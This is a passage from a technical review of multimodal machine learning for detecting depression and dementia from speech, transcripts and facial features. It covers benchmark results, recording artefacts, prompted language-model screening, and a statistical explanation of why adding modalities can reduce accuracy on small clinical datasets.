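|---|---|---|
| Speech features only | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Marked transcript only | 92.6% | 88.6% |
| Plain transcript and all speech features | 89.8% | 88.0% |
| Marked transcript and Whisper features | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| Marked transcript and all speech features | 95.4% | 91.6% |

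Adding all the speech features to the marked transcript raised the number of people classified correctly by three in ADReSS and five in ADReSSo. Adding the markers to a system that already had the speech features raised it by six in each. The marked transcript alone did slightly better than the plain transcript combined with every speech feature. Timing therefore seems to be a large part of what the audio contributes, and a language model can use it well when the transcript includes it.

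The differences are small enough that chance may have affected them. Pause markers without elongation markers lowered accuracy on ADReSSo, and elongation markers without pause markers lowered it on both datasets, so the benefit was consistent only when LAPE used both. The ablation also has no result for a plain transcript without speech features, so it doesn't show how much the words achieve alone. All these scores come from the competitions' training data, so they can't be compared directly with the 89.6% that Yuan and colleagues reached on the ADReSS test set.

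Zolnour and colleagues used only text, combining a transformer's embeddings with 110 measures of vocabulary, grammar and repetition. Their system had an F1 of 83.3% on the 71 ADReSSo test participants, and 85.7% when they added descriptions written by a language model to the training data.

Voice models have improved too. *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (Tran, Restar and Kindo, 2026) compares acoustic and transcript models that classify speakers as healthy, mildly impaired or demented. It uses log loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability, so lower scores are better. Assigning equal probabilities to all three groups would score 1.10. The best acoustic model scored 0.830, almost the same as the best transcript model's 0.827. But the acoustic model also used the participant's age, which was one of its most influential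 inputs.

Whisper's encoder did better than either, with a loss of 0.743, and combining it with the transcript model lowered the loss to 0.658. Whisper is a speech recogniser, so its embeddings probably contain much of what the person said as well as how they sounded. An "audio-only" model can therefore use words, just as a "text-only" model can use timing. Speech language models probably capture words too, and one scored 89.3% against 80.2% for a text-only model in Cui and colleagues' study.

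### Silence that predicts dementia

Voice models can score far too high on the original Pitt recordings. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a wav2vec model on only the silences from these recordings, joined together. It identified Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

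| Accuracy with wav2vec | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original sound | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise reduction and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin recordings from a Shanghai hospital | 81.0% | 57.3% |

Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the participants' voices and tested it on the interviewers' voices from the Pitt recordings. It predicted the participant's diagnosis correctly 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. Interviewers may speak differently to someone who is struggling, which could explain part of this result but not the one for silence. The most likely cause is that background noise or recording conditions differed between patients and healthy participants. A study that used the original audio could therefore have found that voice worked better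 than text for reasons unrelated to dementia.

Noise reduction removed most, but perhaps not all, of the problem from ADReSS and ADReSSo. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that a measure of reverberation, or echo, differed between patients and healthy people in the ADReSSo training set but not in the test set. A voice model could learn that difference, do well in cross-validation and then fail on the test set, which is the pattern the organisers' decision tree showed. The difference could also have helped LAPE's speech features, since Wei and colleagues tested only on the training set.

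Removing noise from the recordings can also make voice models less accurate on new speakers. Sun and colleagues trained voice models on different versions of the Pitt recordings and tested them on 56 people from a separate English corpus. Models trained on noise-reduced data often scored higher on their own dataset but lower on the new one. The best result on the new corpus, a macro-F1 of 0.745, came from training on the original Pitt sound. The original sound gave no advantage in their tests within Pitt, so not every voice model relies on the noise as heavily as Liu and colleagues' did.

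The same worry applies to depression. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran a silence test on the 275 DAIC interviews and got the same score from silence as from full recordings, an F1 of 0.74 with wav2vec features. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the Pitt result. They weighted F1 by the size of each group, so calling everyone "not depressed" would already score about 0.66 on their labels. Silence may have matched speech mainly because the model learned little from either.

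Transcripts can have artefacts as well. *PROCESS-2* (2026), which describes a newer English corpus of the same name, reports no significant difference in signal-to-noise ratio between the diagnostic groups, so recording quality looks well balanced. But *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) found that transcripts in plain prose belonged mostly to healthy participants. Transcription style alone separated healthy participants from people with dementia with a balanced accuracy of about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A text model could use that style to classify participants without learning anything about the speaker.

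### Mild impairment in two languages

TAUKADIAL, a 2024 competition, covers mild cognitive impairment, in which people have measurable memory problems but still live independently. *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English* (Luz, De La Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2024) presents its 507 recordings of older people in the United States and Taiwan, each of whom described three pictures. *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that the training set has 129 people, which leaves about 40 for the test.

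Text had no advantage here. The organisers' language features gave a balanced accuracy of 54.7% on the test set, compared with 54.9% for eGeMAPS and 53.3% for all features together. Combining eGeMAPS with wav2vec gave the best result, 59.2%, but it also had the worst cross-validation score of the seven options they tried, 50.9%, so its lead on the test set may be luck. *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions* notes that several later systems did well in cross-validation but scored below 60% on the test set.

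Language features did best at predicting scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory and other abilities. Their typical error was 2.89 points, compared with 3.76 for the best voice features. But for English speakers, the error was 1.75 points and the standard deviation of the scores was only 1.27, so predicting the average score for every English speaker would probably have worked better.

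Poor transcription may be one reason for text's weak results. The competition supplied transcripts only for the English recordings, and entrants used Whisper to transcribe the Chinese ones, according to *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* (2026). Speech recognisers also make more mistakes with patients. On ADReSS, Whisper's word error rate was 28% for healthy people and 40% for people with Alzheimer's disease, according to *Leveraging Prompt Learning and Pause Encoding*. *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026) says that wrong, missing and invented words can distort the linguistic signs of dementia.

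No TAUKADIAL result isolates this effect, and there are other explanations. The organisers needed language features that meant the same in Chinese and English, so they used six simple ones, such as the number of different words and the proportion of pronouns. Mild impairment is also harder to detect. In the training data, impaired participants had a mean MMSE score of 25.8 in TAUKADIAL and 17.0 in ADReSS, while the other participants averaged 29.1 in both.

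Voice has outperformed text in other studies of milder or broader impairment. *CAtCh* (2025) found acoustic features better than linguistic ones for detecting cognitive impairment in general, and suggests that this broader category may not involve the same language problems as dementia. In *Analyzing Multimodal Features of Spontaneous Voice Assistant Commands* (2024), participants made up commands for a voice assistant, and audio features averaged 75% accuracy compared with 62% for text. Short commands give a text model few words to analyze. *Unifying Acoustic Features and Text with Multimodal LLMs for Neurodegenerative Screening* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) reports an even larger lead for audio, 79.4% to 55.6%, but the text model's recall suggests that it put nearly everyone in the same group.

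### From depression to dementia

The Pitt-based results resemble those from E-DAIC in that a good text model is hard to beat and fusion classifies only a few more people correctly. Each set of results also comes mostly from one parent corpus and small test sets. The dementia datasets contain no video, so they provide no evidence about facial cues.

The words are informative for a different reason than in depression interviews, where people may mention the same symptoms that they report on the PHQ-8. Somebody describing the Cookie Theft picture has no reason to mention their memory. Leaving out the sink, using vague words and repeating things are effects of the impairment itself, and the label comes from a clinical assessment instead of a questionnaire about symptoms. Everyone describes the same scene, so the topic cannot reveal who is ill, whereas it probably did in the online PTSD videos.

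Dementia tests therefore need a different kind of transcript from depression tests. Hassan and colleagues used a language model to correct mistakes and delete repeats in depression interviews, which leaves what people said about their lives largely intact. The same cleaning would remove some of the clearest evidence of dementia.

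## Why can language models work with so few labelled patients?

A language model has learned what "I can't sleep" means before it receives any patient data. It then only has to learn from the labelled interviews which meanings go with the diagnosis, and that takes far fewer examples than learning the language from scratch. Speech and face encoders are pretrained too, but mostly on tasks such as recognising words or identifying people, which have less to do with mental health. This explanation fits much but not all of the evidence.

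### Finding a direction

Text encoders learn by predicting words. BERT fills in hidden words, and GPT models predict the next word. To do well on "I lay awake until five, so today I'm ...", a model has to give "exhausted" a higher probability than "refreshed". This training leads the model to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings.

"I can't sleep" and "I slept well" are about the same topic, so their embeddings may be fairly close. They still differ in a consistent way, and "I was up all night again" probably differs from "I went out like a light" in much the same way. A classifier can use that difference. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, calculates a score from the embedding:

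$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Here x is the embedding, w holds one weight for each number in it, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, and people whose embeddings lie further along it get higher scores, which mean a higher probability of depression. If pretraining has put complaints about sleep, mood and energy on one side of the space, a few dozen patients may be enough to find a useful direction. The classifier can then also handle phrases that none of those patients used, because the embeddings of those phrases lie close to those of phrases in the training data.

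Without pretraining, "exhausted" and "worn out" would be unrelated symbols until enough labelled patients had used both.

### How much does fine-tuning have to change?

Many researchers also adjust the language model itself, which may have hundreds of millions of weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why this works with only hundreds or thousands of examples. They restricted the adjustment to a short list of numbers:

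$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, and z is a list of d numbers that training can change. P is a fixed random projection that spreads those d numbers over all the weights. The researchers looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score from adjusting every weight. If full fine-tuning was 85% accurate, for instance, the restricted version had to reach 76.5%. They call this d the intrinsic dimension of the task.

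The intrinsic dimension was surprisingly small. The large version of a model called RoBERTa needed only 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, a task with about 3,700 training examples. BERT's base version needed 1,608. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks every 10,000 updates. It kept falling even though pretraining used none of the tasks' labels, so less remained to be learned for each task.

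This evidence is only suggestive for clinical interviews. The paraphrase task had about 18 examples for each of the 207 numbers, while E-DAIC's training set has 163 people, fewer than one per number. The 90% criterion can also be too lenient. Ishikawa and Duke's combined model was 76% accurate on E-DAIC, so the criterion would require only 68.4%. Calling everyone "not depressed" is 68.7% accurate, so a model could meet the criterion without learning anything.

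### A prompt and no training

Ishikawa and Duke tested this more directly, because one of their models learned almost nothing from the labels. They gave transcripts of the E-DAIC interviews to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They prompted it to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis, estimate the person's score on each PHQ-8 item, add up the scores and give a probability of depression. They did not fine-tune the model or show it any labelled interviews.

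For comparison, they trained a recurrent network on embeddings of what each participant said. Their combined model, from the earlier scoring example, adds the language model's probability to this network's input. For each test, they held out one of the 275 people.

| Model | AUROC | Macro-F1 | Depressed people found (of 86) | Others wrongly flagged (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 0.825 | 0.686 | 58 | 51 |
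| Network trained on text embeddings | 0.647 | 0.621 | 43 | 48 |
| Both | 0.768 | 0.723 | 54 | 34 |

The prompted model ranked people much better than the network that had learned from 274 labelled participants, so its knowledge of depression came from its general training. The labels supplied only the cut-off, which Ishikawa and Duke chose from the training participants each time. The cut-off averaged 0.15, so people counted as depressed if the model gave them a probability of depression above about 15%. The more obvious cut-off of 0.5 would have identified at most the same 58 depressed people, and possibly far fewer.

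However, the prompted model received the whole dialogue, while the network received only the participant's side, where an answer such as "yeah, a couple of years ago" means little without the question. The language model is also far larger than the two encoders that produced the embeddings, and it was prompted for the same questionnaire that defines the label. Ishikawa and Duke think it unlikely that the interviews were in gpt-oss-120b's training data, because access to them is restricted, but they cannot rule it out.

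Text embeddings have also produced better results than the network's. Its balanced accuracy works out at 62%, compared with 89% for Hassan and colleagues' best text model on the official test set. Hassan and colleagues used a different encoder and chose their best model by its test score, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from better embeddings.

### Why did the combination rank people worse?

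The combined model classified 13 more people correctly than the prompt alone. It wrongly flagged 17 fewer people as depressed but missed four more who were. However, it ranked the depressed person above the non-depressed person in about 900 fewer of the 16,254 pairs.

The combined model raised macro-F1 by improving decisions around the cut-off, but lowered AUROC by making the overall ranking worse. Unlike macro-F1, AUROC also drops when a depressed person who is already below the cut-off falls further down the ranking.

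Ishikawa and Duke don't test why, but the design suggests a likely cause. For every turn in the interview, the network received the language model's probability, which was very informative, and 1,792 text features that were much less so. With only 274 people to learn from, it could not reliably determine how much weight to give each input. Text features that fit the training participants by chance would then have moved new people up or down the ranking.

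The test procedure may have contributed. Leaving out one person at a time produces 275 separately trained networks, each scoring one person, whereas the prompted model was the same for everybody. A score of 0.4 from one network may not mean quite the same as 0.4 from another, and such differences add errors when the scores are combined into one ranking.

Ishikawa and Duke also tried adding voice and face features, which did not consistently improve on the combination of text and prompt.

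Prompting looked less impressive in *Why Pre-trained Models Fail* (Zhang, Ahmed and Epps, 2025), which tested older language models on the 35 development interviews of DAIC-WOZ. With only a prompt, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.545 and GPT-4 had 0.571. Speech encoders from an earlier study, trained on the labelled interviews, scored between 0.627 and 0.700. GPT-4's score is close to the 0.60 that gpt-oss-120b's results on E-DAIC imply for the depressed class. So a prompted model can rank people well and still make many wrong yes-or-no decisions.

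### Pretraining on medical text

If a text model's knowledge comes from pretraining, more relevant pretraining should help. *Multimodal Multitask Learning for Predicting Depression Severity and Suicide Risk* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two text encoders on Chinese recordings from 200 people in Taiwan. Half were patients with depression and half were people without it, matched for age and sex. Each spent about a minute describing their recent emotions and circumstances.

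Longformer is a general text encoder designed for long documents, while ERNIE-health was pretrained on Chinese biomedical text. The researchers used wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, a similar speech encoder, for the voice, and combined voice and text by early fusion. The table gives the AUROC for predicting three levels of depression severity and two levels of suicide risk, with a separate model for each task.

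| Input | Depression severity | Suicide risk |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.791 | 0.737 |
| HuBERT | 0.765 | 0.762 |
| Longformer | 0.802 | 0.784 |
| ERNIE-health | 0.877 | 0.833 |
| wav2vec 2.0 and Longformer | 0.873 | 0.838 |
| HuBERT and Longformer | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| wav2vec 2.0 and ERNIE-health | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| HuBERT and ERNIE-health | 0.853 | 0.876 |

ERNIE-health beat Longformer by 0.075 for depression and 0.049 for suicide risk. Adding a voice encoder improved on text alone in seven of the eight comparisons. It raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for Longformer, but only 0.010 for ERNIE-health. For depression severity, adding voice to ERNIE-health gained 0.001 with wav2vec 2.0 and lost 0.024 with HuBERT. With 200 people, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

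The pattern supports the idea that voice partly makes up for a weak text model, and both text encoders here used the same recordings. But the voice models were at a disadvantage because they received only 6.25 seconds of audio per person, while the text models could use up to 512 tokens of the transcript. Suicide risk is an exception, because HuBERT helped ERNIE-health slightly more than it helped Longformer.

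Hu and colleagues attribute ERNIE-health's lead to its medical pretraining. This is plausible, but the two encoders also differ in other ways. Longformer's main strength is handling long texts, which is of little use for one-minute answers. Education could also have affected the results. In the group with the mildest symptoms, 86% had a college degree, compared with 41% in the group with the most severe. A text model might partly detect education from vocabulary and grammar.

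Hu and colleagues also trained single models to predict both outcomes at once. With these models, the best fusion scores in their results table rose to 0.912 for depression and 0.901 for suicide risk, although the abstract gives 0.887 and 0.883.

### What speech encoders learn

Speech encoders are pretrained on a great deal of data too. The difference lies in what they learn to predict, which *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) summarises for the most common ones:

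- wav2vec 2.0 learns by identifying hidden stretches of a recording from the sound around them.
- HuBERT predicts which group of similar sounds a hidden stretch belongs to.
- WavLM does a similar task on recordings with added noise, so it also learns to separate speech from noise.
- Whisper learns to transcribe and translate speech.

None of these tasks requires a model to detect whether a speaker sounds sad. A flat or slow voice may still affect the embedding, but so do the speaker's identity and the recording equipment. The review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) lists channel, language, speaker and sentiment among the information that speech embeddings can contain.

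These encoders process sound in a stack of layers, each of which produces its own embedding. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) reports that the first layers of wav2vec 2.0 mostly encode acoustic detail, and that later layers encode speech sounds, then the identity of words, then their meaning. The last layers become more like the original sound again. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, compared many encoders and found that the last layers are the most specialised for the pretraining task. Whisper's layers become steadily less like the input. Pasad suggests this may be because they retain less of the audio and more of what matters for the text.

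Information about the speaker's voice is strongest in a speech model's early layers. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) found that most speaker characteristics correlated best with layers 1 to 10.

A study's choice of layer therefore affects whether its "voice" model mostly uses the voice or the words. Depression researchers often choose middle layers, where information about words tends to be strong. Zhang and colleagues used layer 8 of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM and layer 10 of HuBERT. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) reports its best F1, 0.561, from layer 8 of a 12-layer WavLM, although it tried only layers 6 to 9 of that model. The last layer is less predictable, because *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) describes a marked drop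 in word information at the end of wav2vec 2.0 but not at the end of HuBERT.

Some speech encoders may be useful partly because they capture the words being spoken. On the Chinese corpus CMDC, *MLlm-DR* (2025) got better results from HuBERT than from WavLM or a plain spectrogram, and it suggests this is because HuBERT's features are closely tied to meaning.

### Does mixing words and voice cause the problem?

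Zhang and colleagues argue that speech encoders do poorly on depression because their embeddings mix what people say with how they say it. To separate the two, they trained a new embedding to resemble the speech encoder's output while differing from an embedding of the transcript. With WavLM as the speech encoder, this raised the average F1 from 0.647 to 0.755.

The evidence is weaker than that improvement suggests. Across five embedding sizes for each of three speech encoders, the separated embeddings beat the ordinary ones in only five of the fifteen cases. For WavLM, an embedding size of 300 worked well, but the other four sizes all scored below the original 0.647. The test group had only 35 people, 12 of them depressed, so picking the best of several sizes could produce a large gain by luck.

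They also ran a simulation in which a classifier had a higher F1 with two independent features (0.944) than with two overlapping ones (0.875). But the second overlapping feature was a noisy copy of the first, so it added little new information. A lower score would be expected whether or not mixing is itself harmful.

*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025), however, found that wav2vec 2.0 encodes speech sounds, tones and speakers in largely separate directions. In principle, a classifier could then use information about the voice and ignore the rest. But the right directions may be hard to find with a hundred patients, because differences between speakers are much larger than any effect of depression.

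### How much of a voice model's score comes from words?

In *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026) present a model that estimates depression from at least 30 seconds of speech, and they describe it as relying on the sound instead of the words. To test this, they used a speech synthesiser to clone the voice in each of 590 test recordings and had every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. They repeated the test with a passage from *1984*.

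The AUROC was 0.79 on the original recordings, 0.69 for *Frankenstein* and 0.67 for *1984*. The model evidently used some of the words, but could still distinguish people to some extent without them.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Part of this model had learned to reproduce BERT's text embeddings from sound, so it probably relies on words more than most voice models do. Cloning may also remove hesitations and slow speech, and the model had never been trained on synthetic voices reading novels. Some of the remaining AUROC may come from the speaker's sex and approximate age, which a cloned voice still reveals, rather than from signs of depression.

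Abramenko and colleagues also compared speech encoders that were pretrained differently. Two speech-recognition encoders from the Whisper family had AUROCs of 0.687 and 0.668, while two encoders trained to verify a speaker's identity had 0.640 and 0.630. The smaller Whisper encoder is about the same size as the identity encoders, so size does not explain its lead. The amount of training data might explain it, since Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech and the identity encoders on about 4,000.

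### What face encoders learn

Face-recognition encoders are even less suited to detecting depression. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that they learn to place images of the same person close together and images of different people far apart. Photos of the same person smiling and looking miserable should therefore get similar embeddings, although a depression model needs to tell them apart.

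Embeddings from models trained to identify people also contain other information. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, found that hair colour and image contrast influence the embeddings. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) showed that a simple classifier could predict the camera angle and source dataset from the embeddings of encoders that recognise people by their bodies. If patients and healthy participants sat in different rooms, a model could use such information as a shortcut.

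Most of the interview studies use OpenFace's action units, which avoid some of this because they measure facial movements directly. But they don't show what the movements mean. A smile can be happy or merely polite, and a model has to learn how sixteen minutes of facial movements relate to depression almost entirely from a small clinical dataset.

### Does voice catch up with more labels?

If text leads mainly because it needs fewer labels, its lead should shrink in large datasets. Abramenko and colleagues trained on 23,743 people and tested on another 5,353. Their BERT-based text model had an AUROC of 0.747 for depression, and their basic voice model had 0.740. Further training the voice model to give similar scores to different clips of the same person raised its AUROC to 0.771. Adding the text model's score to the improved voice model's gave 0.789.

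*Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening* (Lu, Harati and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with 11,000 users of an app that asked them questions. The voice and text models both had an AUROC of at least 0.80.

These results fit the explanation but do not prove it. Abramenko and colleagues' participants talked about topics like a favourite holiday or sport, which gave the text model fewer direct references to symptoms than a clinical interview would. Their voice model was also built on Whisper, so it could use words as well as sound. A better test would be to train the same voice and text models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people from one dataset and compare how quickly each improves.

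The topics people talk about may matter more than the number of labels. With almost no help from labels, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.825 on interviews that covered sleep, mood and therapy. Abramenko and colleagues' best model had 0.789 on short recordings about everyday topics, after training on labelled data from more than 23,000 people. The groups and labels differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the large labelled dataset did not make up for the recordings' short length and everyday topics.

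### Results that fit less well

A pretrained language model can still need a lot of training data if researchers fine-tune it. Zhang and colleagues adapted Llama 2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to use transcripts together with symbols for events in the sound, such as the vocal folds starting to vibrate. The model reached an F1 of 0.695 when they enlarged the training set with up to 1,000 random excerpts from each interview, but only 0.33 without the extra excerpts. WavLM's score also fell, from 0.700 to 0.451, when the number of excerpts dropped from 1,000 to 100. The excerpts came from the same 107 people, so they added variety but no new patients. Pretraining seems to save the most data when researchers use the language model's answers or embeddings without fine-tuning it.

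Text models can also do well without pretraining. In Fisher and colleagues' meta-analysis, the pooled accuracy was 0.86 for features based on word lists (five studies) and 0.81 for features from transformers, the kind of network behind BERT and GPT (eighteen studies). Word lists, like pretraining, bring in knowledge from outside the clinical dataset. The people who compiled them had already decided which words express sadness or anger, so the models did not have to learn this from the labelled patients.

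Speech researchers have also built expert knowledge into hand-designed features such as eGeMAPS. Chen and colleagues found that hand-designed voice features beat a large pretrained audio encoder on C-MIND.

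## How can adding a modality make predictions worse?

Adding voice data to transcripts can make predictions worse because the model has more to estimate from the same participants, and the extra errors can outweigh the extra information. A network that trains on several modalities at once can also learn one of them badly, even with hundreds of thousands of examples. Recruiting more participants reduces the estimation errors but may not solve the training problem.

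### What the voice adds, and what a model can learn

With unlimited data, adding a second modality cannot make the best possible predictor worse. A predictor that used the exact probability of depression for every combination of transcript and voice would ignore the voice wherever it added nothing. A real model has to learn from a limited number of training participants what to ignore.

Complementary information is what the voice reveals about the label to someone who already has the transcript:

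$$I(y;\text{audio}\mid\text{text}) = H(y\mid\text{text}) - H(y\mid\text{text},\text{audio})$$

Here y is the label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose that half of the people who give a certain kind of answer are depressed, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose also that half of these people speak in a flat voice, and that 80% of those with a flat voice are depressed, compared with 20% of the rest. Hearing the voice reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so it adds 0.28 bits of information. Averaging this reduction over all transcripts gives the complementary information, which is never negative.

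A voice model's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much voice adds to the transcript. In the online PTSD videos, voice alone predicted the label well, but most of that information was already in the transcript. Voice can also predict poorly alone but help when combined with the transcript, as when a tone of voice matters only because the words are "I'm fine".

Complementary information is also a poor guide to what a model can learn from a hundred people. A speech recogniser computes its transcript from the recording, so the transcript cannot contain anything about the participant that the recording lacks, and I(y; text | audio) is zero. Text models still often beat voice models, because a model needs fewer labelled participants to learn to use the information in transcript form. *Few-Shot Multimodal Medical Imaging* (Mohsin and Abdulrashid, 2025) also uses conditional mutual information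 to define the value of adding patient records to scans, and notes that a positive value does not guarantee better predictions on new cases.

### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers to show how useful voice features can lower accuracy. Half of the n training participants are depressed. Each person has p features, which are independent of each other and have a variance of 1 within each group (an "identity covariance"). The classifier is a nearest-mean rule. It averages the features of the depressed participants, does the same for the others, and assigns each new person to the group with the nearer average. Its accuracy is roughly

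$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sqrt{D + 4p/n}}\right)$$

D is the squared distance between the two groups' true means, so it measures how much the features differ between the groups. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, using the normal distribution. The formula follows in four steps:

1. Each group has n/2 people, so each estimated mean has an error variance of 2/n per feature. The difference between the two estimated means has an error variance of 4/n per feature.
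2. The squared length of the line between the true means is D. Errors in p features add about 4p/n, so the estimated line has a squared length of about D + 4p/n.
3. The rule scores a new person by their position along the estimated line, measured from its midpoint and multiplied by its length. A depressed person's score averages D/2, because the errors point in random directions and tend to cancel. Its standard deviation is the length of the line, √(D + 4p/n).
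4. The rule is right about a depressed person when the score is above zero. The probability of this is Φ of the mean divided by the standard deviation, which gives the formula. By symmetry, the same holds for people who are not depressed.

*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proves a more general version, which reduces to this formula when the groups are the same size. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) reaches the same result in different notation and traces it to work from 1967.

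Suppose the text gives 10 features with D = 1.5, and the voice adds 88 features, the number in eGeMAPS, and raises D to 2.0. The voice therefore contains complementary information.

| Training participants | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, text and voice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 480 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 0.73 | 0.76 |

With 100 participants, the text model is already within about two points of the best it can do, while fusion is ten points short of its own limit. Fusion has the higher limit but needs about 480 participants to catch up. Setting the two accuracies equal gives this crossing point:

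$$n^{*} = \frac{4\,(D_t^2\,p_f - D_f^2\,p_t)}{D_t\,D_f\,(D_f - D_t)}$$

The subscript t stands for text and f for fusion. The crossing point depends heavily on the number and quality of the voice features:

| Voice features added | D with voice | Fusion accuracy, 100 participants | Participants needed to match text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 2.0 | 0.66 | 481 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 73 |
| 88 | 3.0 | 0.72 | 77 |
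| 88 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 3,248 |
| 768 | 2.0 | 0.57 | 4,561 |

Reducing the voice features from 88 to 20 without losing information helps about as much as tripling what the voice adds to D. The last row uses 768 features, a common size for a speech encoder's embedding. If those features contain no more information than the 88, a model that combines text and voice needs thousands of participants to match the text-only model.

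When estimation errors dominate, accuracy depends mainly on D/√p. In the example, fusion has 9.8 times as many features as text, so D would have to be about three times as large to compensate, but it is only a third larger. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) describes the same trade-off, in which the signal stops growing once a model has all the useful features, while the harm from including the rest grows with √p.

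Fan and Fan showed this in a simulation with 30 training examples per class and 4,500 features, about 90 of which differed between the classes. When they ranked the features by how clearly each one separated the training groups and kept the number of top features that worked best, the error rate was 1.3%. With all 4,500 features, it was 25.2%. The estimate of each feature's mean was reasonably accurate, but the small errors added up over thousands of features.

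Adding a modality can reduce accuracy even more with a more flexible classifier. Linear discriminant analysis also estimates how the features vary together, and *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* shows that this multiplies the number inside Φ by √(1 − p/n). In the example with 100 participants, this lowers text accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.70, but it lowers fusion accuracy from 0.66 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Fusion loses more because its 98 features leave almost no data for estimating how they vary together.

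The formula applies to text as well as voice. In this example, the text has only 10 features because a pretrained language model can summarise an interview in a few useful numbers, as in Sadeghi and colleagues' study, which used 14. Raw text embeddings can cause the same problem as voice features, and probably did in Ishikawa and Duke's combined model.

The example also doesn't show that fusion must do worse than text alone at small sample sizes. The nearest-mean rule weights every feature equally, although the voice features are much less reliable. If the rule multiplied the voice part of the score by 0.16, fusion would score 0.712 with 100 participants, slightly above the 0.707 for text. But a researcher would have to know that weight in advance or estimate it from the same 100 participants, which would introduce more error.

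### Why the guarantees do not reach clinical datasets

Some researchers have tried to prove that multimodal learning is better. Huang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, study models with two parts: an encoder that turns the inputs into a representation, and a classifier that turns the representation into a prediction. Their Theorem 1 compares the expected loss on new examples, r, for two sets of modalities. Applied to text alone and to all modalities together, it states that

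$$r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{text}} \le \gamma + 8L\,\mathfrak{R}_n + \frac{4C}{\sqrt{n}} + 2C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with a probability of at least 1 − δ/2. The terms on the right have these meanings:

- γ compares the two learned representations. For each one, take the lowest loss that any classifier could reach with it, then subtract the text figure from the multimodal figure. A negative γ means that the multimodal representation is better.
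- 𝕽ₙ is the Rademacher complexity of the multimodal models, which measures how well they can fit random labels. L describes how smooth the loss function is.
- C is the largest possible loss, and the last two terms allow for an unlucky sample.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. The loss must be smooth and bounded. The true representation and the true classifier must be among the candidate models. The multimodal candidates must include every model that ignores some of the inputs. The theorem is also about the model with the lowest training loss, so it applies in practice only if training finds that model.

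DAIC-WOZ has 107 training participants. With δ = 0.05, which corresponds to a confidence of 97.5%, the last two terms are 0.39C and 0.53C, which add up to 0.91C, or 91% of the largest possible loss. At 95% confidence, the total is 0.86C. Even without the complexity term, the theorem would guarantee a benefit only if the multimodal representation were better by nearly the whole range of the loss. Reducing the two terms to a total of 0.05C would take about 36,000 participants.

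The theorem cannot support a claim that fusion helps with 107 people, but the calculation is not evidence that fusion fails at that size, because bounds like this are often much looser than real performance. Huang and colleagues prove that γ is zero or negative for a particular linear model and leave the general case open.

They derive a rule for choosing modalities from a second theorem. With K for the complexity of each set of models, it says to add modalities if

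$$\hat{L}_{\text{text}} - \hat{L}_{\text{all}} \ge \sqrt{\frac{K_{\text{all}}}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{K_{\text{text}}}{n}}$$

The left side is how much the extra modalities reduce the training loss, and the right side is the penalty for the added complexity, which shrinks as n grows. If complexity were the number of features in the worked example, the right side would be 0.65 with 107 participants and 0.07 with 10,000. The rule leaves out constants, so the trend matters more than the exact values.

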